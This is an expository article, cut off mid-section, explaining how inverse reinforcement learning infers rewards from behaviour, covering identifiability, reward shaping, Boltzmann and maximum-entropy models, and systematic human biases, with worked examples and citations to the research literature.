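# Inferring values from behaviour that departs from reward maximisation

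## How inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's objective from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the objective as numerical rewards, and an algorithm learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The rewards are easy to write down for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody knows how to write them down for most of what people care about. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the subject across machine learning and economics, borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An observer can watch people scramble eggs, and IRL tries to infer a reward function from such observations. A reward function is a rule that assigns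 a number to each situation and action to represent what the agent is after.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem in 1998. Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". If an agent always acts optimally, an observer can infer its goals from its actions, at least in part. But people dither, misjudge, plan badly and eat things they meant not to eat, so an action may show what they want or only where they went wrong. To see how much an observer can still learn from such people, it helps to start with an agent that never makes a mistake, although even its actions reveal less about its goals than one might hope.

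### The Markov decision process

Nearly all work on IRL describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its main parts are:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the number the agent earns for taking action a in state s (some authors let it depend on the state alone, or on the next state as well);
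- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step from now and as 8.1 if it comes two steps from now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything else that affects what happens next, such as how hungry the agent is.

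A policy, written π, is the rule for what the agent does in each state, or with what probability. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to the policy. For a policy that picks action a in state s, value obeys a recursion that bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

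The sum runs over the possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for this step plus the discounted average value of the next state. The right-hand side is also defined for actions the policy would not pick. It is then usually called Q(s, a), the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it only picks actions with the highest Q.

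A reward function specifies what an agent is after, but does not produce behaviour by itself. The planner is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, which determines what the agent does. It captures all of the agent's skill, biases and limitations. A perfect planner returns an optimal policy for any reward function it receives, while a bad one might return a policy of taking whatever is closest.

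The observer sees the policy, or a sample of it, but never the planner, so every IRL method has to assume a planner, called its behavioural model. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most current methods use one of three models. The first, used by Ng and Russell, assumes that the agent acts optimally. The other two allow for some randomness. In Boltzmann-rationality, the agent is more likely, but not certain, to choose better actions, and in a related model, the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable.

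### The test that a candidate reward must pass

If the observer assumes that the agent acts optimally, the inverse problem is to find the reward functions for which the agent's policy is optimal. The observer knows that policy, the states, the actions, the transition function and the discount factor.

Ng and Russell found an exact test for this. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it in matrix form for rewards that depend only on the state, so that a candidate reward R is just a list of numbers, one per state. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, and Pₐ the table when it takes action a in every state instead. The Bellman recursion becomes V = R + γPV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The observed policy is optimal exactly when no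 other action would land the agent, on average, somewhere of higher value, which means PV ≥ PₐV in every state and for every action. Put the expression for V into that inequality and the test is:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

The observed policy is optimal if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities in which the observer knows everything except the reward function R. A candidate reward is consistent with the policy only if it satisfies every inequality.

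A small example shows how little the inequalities reveal about the reward. Suppose a person in a flat with a kitchen, a study and a bedroom can walk from any room to any other or stay put, and the observer finds that they always go to the kitchen and stay there. The kitchen's value is then R(kitchen)/(1 − γ), and the study's value is R(study) + γ · V(kitchen). The first must be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to R(kitchen) ≥ R(study). The same reasoning applies to the bedroom. However long the observer watches, they learn only that the kitchen is at least as good as each of the other rooms. Rewards of (1, 0, 0), (100, 0, 99) and (5, 5, 5) for kitchen, study and bedroom all satisfy the inequalities.

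Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and saw it as a key issue from the start. It was later named partial identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, however much of it the observer sees. Their remedy was to choose, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by as wide a margin as possible, which linear programming can find quickly. This produces a single answer but adds no evidence, since a person who mildly prefers the kitchen behaves just like one who can't stand the other two rooms.

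### Which ambiguities do harm

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, but some of it leads to false predictions. We can tell which by considering what happens when the agent's surroundings change.

The (5, 5, 5) solution makes every room equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Amin and Singh point out that no series of further experiments can rule this solution out, because an indifferent agent might do anything, including behave like an agent with real preferences. The solution is useless for prediction, but it is easy to spot, and in practice researchers assume that the agent wants something.

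Amin and Singh prove that adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change what an optimal agent does in any environment. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states and then dividing by 3 gives (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and the same behaviour is optimal under both. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an extra 5 per step adds 50 to the value of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. Adding a constant is only harmless if the process never ends. If the agent can end it, for instance by quitting a game, a bonus per step gives it a reason to continue. Because the inferred rewards have no natural unit, those inferred for two different people can't show which of them wants something more.

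The third kind of change, potential-based shaping, is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and change the reward for going from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′). The extra step of discounting reduces the subtracted amount to γΦ(s′), so the two terms cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent's actions can't change it.

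Suppose γ = 0.9 and a person at home can take the bus to town or the footpath to the park, after which the day ends. They like riding the bus, which is worth 1 to them, and everything else is worth 0. If we then set Φ(park) = 10 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, walking to the park gives a reward of 9 and leaving it gives −10, which is discounted to −9 when valued from home. The walk is still worth 0 in total and the bus is still worth 1. The person takes the bus under either reward function, so an observer who sees that choice can't tell the two apart.

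Suppose the observer has settled on the shaped version and stored it by state and action, with 9 for taking the footpath from home and −10 for leaving the park. The council then reroutes the footpath so that it leads to town, as the bus does. Nobody goes to the park any more, so the −10 never applies. The stored reward is now 9 for walking and 1 for the bus, so the observer predicts that the person will walk, but the person still takes the bus.

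Rawat and Rust state the general result that shaping, once averaged into rewards for state and action, leaves behaviour the same under the old transition probabilities but can change it under new ones. Attaching the 9 to arriving in the park instead of to walking would have helped, but the observer would have had to know to do this. The footpath had never ended in town before, so no observation showed what a walk to town was worth.

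Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions rank all possible policies in the same order within one environment if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of shaping, positive rescaling, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. Moving reward in this way depends on the transition probabilities, so it preserves the ranking only while those probabilities stay the same. Their longer 2024 paper concludes that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity causes no trouble if the learnt reward is used in the environment it came from, but that this is not guaranteed in other environments.

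An optimal agent's behaviour leaves even more open than this, because it only shows the agent's favourite option. In the flat, the observer learns nothing about how the study compares with the bedroom. The rewards (100, 0, 99) and (100, 99, 0) fit the behaviour equally well, but they predict opposite choices if the kitchen is locked. This is probably the most damaging of the ambiguities, but the observer can resolve it by locking the kitchen and watching where the agent goes. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who is free to set the transition probabilities can recover any non-constant reward up to an added constant and a change of unit, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. Few people who study human beings have that freedom. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for agents whose choices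 include a certain kind of randomness, and it only requires observing them with the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough.

### Why anyone wants the reward

A program can also copy people's behaviour without inferring a reward, by learning which action they take in each state. For some purposes that is enough. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses IRL to imitate an expert. Its algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features (for a driver, perhaps speed and distance from other cars), so a policy that accumulates the same amount of each feature as the expert receives the same reward, whatever the weights are.

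However, a policy that copies behaviour tends to fail when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". A policy trained to imitate the original walk failed completely, whereas an agent that had the inferred reward and could relearn how to earn it developed a new crawling gait. Economists want to infer the reward for much the same reason. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied so little that past behaviour gives hardly any direct evidence about what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences and then computed how people with those preferences would respond to other tax rates.

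Forecasts of this kind depend on the assumptions used to pick one reward out of the many that fit. They can still be accurate. Rawat and Rust cite work in which a model estimated only on the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. They also warn that a car trained on city driving may do badly in the country if the inferred reward reflects features of city traffic rather than what drivers want.

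Another reason to infer the objective instead of copying the behaviour is to do better than the demonstrator. A program that copies a mediocre driver will also be mediocre, but one that inferred what the driver was trying to do might do it well. If the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, however, there is nothing to improve, and the observer will interpret each of the driver's mistakes as a preference, such as a liking for late braking. Improving on the demonstrator therefore requires a behavioural model that allows for error. Rawat and Rust point out that humans evidently aren't perfect optimisers at chess, since the program AlphaZero beats every human, and that there is still "relatively little work" on inferring rewards from agents whose rationality is limited.

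Some people want the reward itself because they want to understand the person they are observing. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health researcher who wants to know how doctors trade risk against benefit. A false reward is good enough for imitation if it produces the right behaviour, but for understanding someone, as Skalse and Abate stress, the inferred preferences have to match the real ones as faithfully as possible. The same is true of any machine meant to help people get what they want.

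### Revealed preference

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before machine learning existed. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in the 1930s, a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable shows that they prefer the first, or at least don't prefer the second. The economist needs to observe only the choice, not the shopper's state of mind. IRL applies the same idea to sequences of choices, where people often do something for what it leads to and not for itself. Economists did this too, with the dynamic discrete choice models of the 1980s, and Kang proves that the main version of those models and a leading form of IRL are the same model after some normalising. Both traditions also share a difficulty with revealed preference. If choice is the only evidence of preference and the observer takes every choice at face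 value, the observer can never conclude that someone chose something they don't prefer.

### A hundred evenings of fruit and cake

An invented data set, small enough to do sums on by hand, makes the difficulty concrete. Over 100 evenings a person chooses between fruit and cake after dinner. They take fruit 70 times and cake 30 times. The observer also knows on which evenings the person was hungry:

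| | Cake | Fruit | Evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Not hungry | 2 | 58 | 60 |
| All evenings | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In MDP terms, there are two states, hungry and not hungry, and two actions. Estimated from the counts, the person's policy is to take cake 70% of the time when hungry and about 3% of the time otherwise. An observer who left hunger out of the state would see only that the person takes cake on 30% of evenings.

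Someone who shops for this person wants to know whether to buy cake, and the table is consistent with several explanations. Perhaps the person prefers fruit, and the 30 evenings of cake are noise, meaning random slips. Perhaps they want to eat well but plan badly, either skipping lunch without foreseeing what they will reach for at nine in the evening or giving far too much weight to the next five minutes. Perhaps hunger brings on a craving that makes them take the cake and is gone an hour later, though they never valued cake. Or perhaps they do like cake and value it more on an empty stomach, in which case they made no mistake on the 28 hungry evenings when they ate it.

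## Choices that vary at random

An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly can learn almost nothing from someone who eats fruit on some evenings and cake on others. A perfect chooser who even slightly preferred one would eat it every evening, so the observer can only conclude that the person doesn't care which they eat. To learn more, the observer needs a behavioural model in which the agent sometimes takes the worse option. In the usual model, bad mistakes are rarer than small ones.

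### The Boltzmann formula

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions available in state s and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Q(s, a) assumes that the agent acts optimally after this choice. The constant β measures how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the agent picks every action with equal probability. As β grows, the agent picks the best action more often, and in the limit of infinite β it always does, like the perfect chooser.

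With two options, the odds that the agent chooses the better one are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in value. If β = 1, the agent takes an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and an option that is better by 5 more than 99% of the time. By contrast, an agent that presses the wrong button at random one time in twenty errs just as often when the mistake costs a house as when it costs a penny, so an observer can't infer the stakes from its error rate.

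### How much better fruit is than cake

Suppose that each evening's choice is independent of the others and affects nothing later, so that the value of an option is just its reward. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, 70 evenings of fruit against 30 of cake give

β × (R(fruit) − R(cake)) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

With only 100 evenings, the standard error is about 0.22, so the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 1.2. The calculation also pools all the evenings, although the hungry ones give a very different result from the rest.

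The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 10 with β = 0.085 fits as well as a gap of 0.1 with β = 8.5, though the first describes someone who loves fruit but chooses carelessly, and the second someone who chooses carefully but has only a slight preference. Observing more evenings would make the estimate of 0.85 more precise without separating its two factors. This matters little when the observer studies one person whose β stays the same, because rewards have no natural unit. But it makes comparisons ambiguous, since another person who takes fruit 90% of the time may like it more or may make fewer mistakes.

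The same problem can arise within one person. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing the constant β with a function of the state, β(s), which would allow for someone who chooses carelessly when tired. But the observer then knows only the product of β(s) and the reward in each state, and so cannot compare how strongly the person feels in one state with how strongly they feel in another.

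Still, random error of this kind helps the observer. A perfect chooser who took fruit on all 100 evenings would reveal only an ordering, whereas a noisy chooser also reveals the relative strengths of their preferences. If the same person takes fruit over crisps 60% of the time, β times the reward gap between fruit and crisps is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so their preference for fruit over cake is roughly twice as strong as their preference for fruit over crisps. The observer can also predict a choice they have never seen. Crisps should beat cake by 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, so the person should choose crisps about 61% of the time. If they choose crisps 90% of the time, the model is wrong. Likewise, the perfect chooser who always went to the kitchen showed nothing about how the study compared with the bedroom, whereas a noisy chooser would sometimes go to each, and more often to the better one. Lawrence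 Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that some systematic errors can be informative too.

### Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods

The Boltzmann formula assigns a probability to every choice the observer saw, given a candidate reward function. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the data under that candidate. In Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, the observer starts with a prior probability for each reward function, multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales. The result is the posterior, the probability of each reward function given the data. There are too many reward functions to list, so in practice an algorithm draws a sample from the posterior.

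In the fruit example, the data are about 3,700 times as likely if the scaled gap is 0.85 as they are if the person is indifferent. An observer who initially thought indifference ten times as probable as a taste for fruit would still end up strongly favouring the taste for fruit. But where the data provide no evidence, such as on how the 0.85 divides into β and the gap, the posterior depends entirely on the prior. Older methods also relied on priors but didn't state them. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that Ng and Russell's rule of picking the reward with the widest margin amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero almost everywhere.

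Brian Ziebart and colleagues reached a similar formula by different reasoning in 2008. They described each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and added up how much of each feature the observed people accumulated. Many probability distributions over routes match those totals. They picked the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, on the grounds that it assumes the least beyond the data. In that distribution, the probability of a whole route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is a weighted sum of its features. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's feature totals match the observed ones. Rawat and Rust note that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data held back for testing.

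The first version, which weights whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward, is biased when actions have uncertain results. For example, a safe option worth 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal chances are both worth 1 on average, so a Boltzmann-rational agent would take each half the time. The first version instead gives the safe option a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.7 and the gamble ½ · exp(0) + ½ · exp(2) ≈ 4.2. It therefore predicts that people gamble 61% of the time, and an observer using it would misread ordinary caution. Maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010, removes this bias by counting only the randomness in the agent's choices, not the randomness of the world.

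A maximum-causal-entropy agent behaves as if it received its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy at every step. For a single choice, it follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Over several steps, the two models predict different behaviour because the causal-entropy agent values having options later. Suppose a walker can turn left, where there is one route to the office, or right, where the street soon forks into three. All four routes are equally good. A Boltzmann-rational walker sees equal values at the first corner and turns left half the time. For a causal-entropy walker with λ = 1, the street to the right is worth an extra ln 3, so they turn right three times as often as left and take each of the four routes 25% of the time. Machine-learning researchers call the Boltzmann walker's pattern label bias, and Rawat and Rust count its removal as an advantage of causal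 entropy. However, an experiment with nearly this layout suggests that people don't choose routes the way the causal-entropy model predicts.

### When noise identifies the reward

When choices have consequences, we can infer the values of the options from how often someone chooses each one, but not the rewards that produce those values. Suppose someone practises the piano on 69% of evenings and otherwise watches television. With λ = 1, the value of practising is 0.8 higher than that of watching television. They may enjoy practising, or they may dislike it and look forward to playing well tomorrow.

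Cao and colleagues describe exactly how much remains open for a causal-entropy agent observed in one environment. Take any function v that gives a number to each state. Then

R(s, a) = λ · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

is the one reward function that makes the observed policy π the agent's best policy and v its value function. The last two terms are potential-based shaping again. With n states and k actions there are n × k unknown rewards, while the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward λ · ln π(a | s), which fits any behaviour perfectly by treating every action as if the agent wanted it for itself. Rawat and Rust use this reward as a warning, since it generally differs from the true one.

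Observing choices under a second discount factor can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Let x be the reward for practising tonight minus the reward for watching television, and let y be the benefit of practising that arrives tomorrow, with no rewards after that. The observer knows that x + 0.9y = 0.8 when γ = 0.9. Suppose they then observe a less patient person, with the same rewards but γ = 0.5, who practises exactly half the time, so x + 0.5y = 0. Subtracting the equations gives y = 2 and x = −1, which means that practising is worse than television tonight but brings a larger benefit tomorrow.

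The two pianists illustrate the theorem of Cao and colleagues that two discount factors or environments determine the reward, up to an added constant, if they differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses this condition exactly in terms of shaping. The reward cannot be identified if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same result. The environments usually differ enough when actions have varied effects. But a reward that is identifiable in theory may still be hard to estimate from real data. If the two pianists had discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.05 in the measured difference would shift the estimate of y by 5.

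Cao and colleagues also find cases where one agent is enough. If the rewards stay the same as a known deadline approaches, the agent faces the same choice with less time left, which can substitute for a second environment. This requires a known reward at the deadline and actions varied enough to separate the effects of the different states.

All these results assume that the agent chooses as the formula describes and that the observer knows λ, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Knowing λ lets the observer determine the scale of the reward, which Amin and Singh's results for perfect choosers leave undetermined. An observer who doesn't know λ can recover only the product of λ and the reward, such as 0.85. The theorem also assumes exact choice probabilities, which a finite sample can only estimate.

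### Tastes the analyst cannot see

Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s but interpret it differently. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model, the person never makes a mistake. Each option's total reward is a part the analyst can model plus a private part, ε, that only the chooser knows, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. On a given evening, ε might include a memory of a good cake or a dislike of the pears in the bowl. If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale σ, the analyst will see choices that follow the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ.

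John Rust extended this to sequences of choices in 1987, which gave economics its dynamic discrete choice models. Maximum causal entropy is the form of IRL that matches them. Rawat and Rust show that the average private taste for whatever the person picks equals σ times the entropy of their policy, so the two models produce the same values and choice probabilities.

Whether the person would be better off without cake in the house depends on why they sometimes choose it over fruit. In units where β = 1, let cake be worth 0 and fruit 0.85. If the cake evenings were errors, the person now gets 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59 per evening on average, and removing the cake would raise that to 0.85, a gain of about 0.25. If the person had a private reason on each of those evenings, having both options is worth ln(exp(0.85) + 1) ≈ 1.20 per evening, and removing the cake would reduce that to 0.85, a loss of about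 0.36. Observing more evenings like these could not show which explanation is right, because any given sequence of choices has the same probability under both.

Rawat and Rust side with the economists against a literal reading of the entropy bonus, because it isn't clear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They also mention a third derivation, by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which learning about the options takes effort and people stop before they are sure which is best. This derivation yields the same formula for a single choice. The person might still wish they had chosen otherwise, although looking harder might not have been worth the effort.

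The economic tradition is unusually explicit about what else an analyst must assume. Counting hunger as part of the state, the fruit example has two states and two actions, so the observed policy consists of just two numbers. The unknowns are four rewards, four probabilities of being hungry the next evening, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust describe the usual ways to close the gap:

- Analysts often take the discount factor as given. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved that choices can reveal it, but only with restrictions on the rewards and on what the person believes.
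- For beliefs, the standard assumption is rational expectations, which means that the probabilities in the person's head match the real ones. The analyst can then estimate them from what happened. Methods that never estimate those probabilities, and learn directly from observed transitions, still make this assumption implicitly.
- For rewards, the analyst may fix one "anchor" action in each state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang set the reward for quitting the story to zero.

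A wrong anchor distorts the inferred rewards without worsening the fit, so the error can't be detected from the data. An analyst who assumes the agent's beliefs are accurate will attribute the effects of a false belief to preference. Occasionally it is safer to assume the reward and infer the beliefs, as Axel Anderson and colleagues did with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game.

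### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann formula treats each choice as an independent random draw, so if the observer already knows the reward, a person's past choices carry no information about the next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. The formula still predicts B on the fifth day. Most onlookers would expect A, because people have habits and keep making the same mistakes.

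The consequences are worse for an observer who doesn't know the reward. Suppose there are only two routes, with B better by 1 and β = 1. A person who erred independently each day would take route A with probability 27%, and would take it four days in a row with probability of about 0.5%. An observer who assumed independent errors would therefore conclude from four days on A that the person likes A, and would become surer with each further day. But if the person chose a route once and then kept to it, the probability of four days on A is 27%, and any number of days amounts to a single observation. The observer would learn more from watching many people for a day each, if they shared the same preferences.

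Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann model to whole policies instead of single actions. The probability that a person has policy π is proportional to exp(β · J(π)), where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. The person draws a policy once and keeps it, so an observer can use a few actions to update their beliefs about which policy it is. Laidlaw and Dragan approximated this distribution with a neural network and tested it on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks cooperate to make and deliver soup, and whose rules make the reward clear. In all three kitchen layouts, the standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' moves no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on a separate set of human games, although it used no human data beyond the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.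 Artificial partners trained with the new model also cooperated better with a simulated human than partners trained with the standard one.

That is strong evidence against independent errors, at least in a fast game where players fall into routines. However, Laidlaw and Dragan did not infer any rewards in the experiment. They expect that a better predictor would also infer rewards better, but leave this to future work. They have a stronger case that a model that can't explain behaviour under a known reward is unlikely to recover an unknown one. Both models also assume that people are usually close to optimal, so neither suits someone who is consistently far off.

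### Near-duplicate options

The favourite that the formula identifies also depends on how the observer lists the options. Suppose the fruit bowl holds apples, pears and bananas, and the person takes each equally often. If the observer counts "fruit" as one option, the formula puts it ahead of cake by 0.85. If the observer lists the fruits separately, the person takes each on about 23% of evenings and cake on 30%, so the formula puts cake ahead of each fruit by ln(30/23.3) ≈ 0.25.

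This is the duplicates problem, which economists noticed soon after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the choice rule behind the formula in 1959. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that it arises throughout robotics, where the options are paths through continuous space and every path has countless near-copies. They tested it in an online experiment in which participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, both similar to the one already there. In this group 41% went left, whereas the Boltzmann formula applied to whole paths predicts 23%.

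Their own model, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of similar paths, so the three on the right count roughly as one. It predicts 47.5%, and the observed 41% was statistically compatible with that prediction but not with 23%. However, the second group had only 37 people, and the result lies between the two predictions. The result is also evidence against the causal-entropy model, which gives all four routes an equal chance, because on a grid without random outcomes it is the same as the model for whole paths.

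Duplicates distort inference as well as prediction. When someone demonstrates a path with many near-copies, any reward that makes the path attractive makes the copies attractive too. Because the copies take a share of the probability, the likelihood of the demonstrated path hardly rises, and the observer learns too little from it. The observer learns too much from a path with few near-copies. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, inference worked better when it used the same model that had generated the demonstrations, so the gain from LESS depends on people choosing the way it assumes.

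Tests on a robot arm gave mixed results. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, in tasks such as keeping it away from a laptop. The algorithm compared each demonstration with a sample of other possible paths. In the laptop task, with a single demonstration and a small sample, LESS gave more consistent conclusions across samples than the Boltzmann model. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the tests could not show which model was more accurate.

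The designer also has to give LESS a list of features for judging similarity. For the fruit bowl, that means deciding whether this person sees an apple and a pear as two options or one.

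## Systematic errors in belief and planning

In models of random choice, an agent knows what every option is worth but sometimes takes a worse one. People often don't know what their options are worth because they lack the information, time or brainpower to find out. The economist Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality. He argued that people in this position look until they find an option that is good enough, rather than searching for the best one, and he called this satisficing.

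Mistakes that come from such limits recur in the same direction. Someone who occasionally misreads the clock will be early about as often as late, whereas someone who underestimates how long things take will be late nearly every time. Averaging over many days cancels out the misreadings but not the underestimates, so watching for longer only makes an observer surer, wrongly, that the second person likes being late.

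Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several short nights. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Researchers who use the Boltzmann formula often acknowledge that it doesn't account for systematic errors. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents a system for inferring people's goals from verbal descriptions, uses the formula because it is a common choice, and notes that it covers only non-systematic deviations.

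The person choosing between fruit and cake could make several kinds of systematic error. They may hold a false belief, such as that skipping lunch won't make them hungry in the evening. They may not think far enough ahead to consider the effects of skipping lunch, though they would predict them correctly if they did. They may foresee the whole evening but weigh it badly, counting only its best moment. Or they may not know yet whether they like cake, and eat it to find out. A reminder about lunch would correct the first two errors, but it wouldn't change how someone weighs what they foresee.

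### A walk to a closed café

A false belief and an odd preference can produce exactly the same act. Suppose someone walks past an open café and continues to another at the far end of the street, which closed last month. A coffee at the near café is worth 3 to them, and the extra walk costs them 1. Let F be the worth of a coffee at the far café, and p the probability they give to finding it open. If it turns out to be closed, they go home without coffee. They walk on if

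p × F − 1 ≥ 3

so the observer learns only that p × F is at least 4. Perhaps the person is certain that the far café is open and likes it a little better (p = 1, F = 4). Perhaps they doubt that it is open but love the place (p = 0.5, F = 8). If the observer could watch the same choice many times over, with Boltzmann noise and a known β, they could estimate the product p × F, but not its two factors.

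If the observer assumes that the person's beliefs are accurate, as economists usually do, then p = 0 and no value of F satisfies the inequality. The observer must then explain the trip by some other reward, and will conclude that the person enjoys the walk, or the sight of a closed café, at least as much as a coffee. A helper who accepted this conclusion might suggest other closed cafés when the person wants an open one.

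The person's choice the next day can show which explanation is right. Someone who wanted coffee now knows that the far café has closed and will stop at the near one, while someone who likes the walk will go to the far one again. Separating p from F is harder, because both are part of the explanation that the person wants coffee. Knowing some other reward in advance would help. If parcels of known value sometimes waited at the far café, the observer could see which ones the person would walk there for, and use that to work out p and then F.

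Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave people a similar puzzle. Participants saw an agent walk to a restaurant (in one version, a noodle shop was closed) and wrote down explanations, without knowing what the agent liked or whether its beliefs were accurate. Explanations based on false beliefs or on preferences ranked above time inconsistency, where the agent's preferences shift as a reward comes closer. The paper's algorithm, which considers all these possibilities at once, produced the same three most plausible explanations as the participants. This shows that the algorithm matches how people interpret each other, but not that their interpretations are correct.

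### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) examines how much various biases harm reward inference, and whether they always do. The researchers simulated their subjects because they couldn't give a human volunteer exactly one bias, or check an inferred reward against the volunteer's real one. Asking volunteers what they want doesn't solve the second problem, since their biases may distort their answers too.

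Their starting point is the Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the best action:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′))

This is the earlier recursion with the agent's choice of action built in. Each bias changes one part of it:

| Part | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann choice | An average in which better actions weigh more replaces the maximum |
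| P | Illusion of control | The agent raises each probability to the power n and rescales |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | The agent multiplies each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales |
| R | Prospect bias | A gain counts as log(1 + R), a loss as −c · log(1 + \|R\|) |
| The sum | Extremal bias | The larger of R and (1 − α)R + αV replaces the sum, so that intense moments outweigh long ones |
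| γ | Myopia | The agent lowers γ, or counts rewards in full for h steps and then ignores them |

The eighth bias is hyperbolic discounting, which makes people especially impatient about the near future. The constants set the strength of each bias. For example, if a step on ice goes where the agent intends 80% of the time and slips otherwise, an agent with n = 2 plans as if the step succeeded 94% of the time.

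Chan and colleagues generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person then took 3, 15 or 30 steps. The observer knew the person's bias and its exact strength, and computed the posterior probability of each of the 64 candidates.

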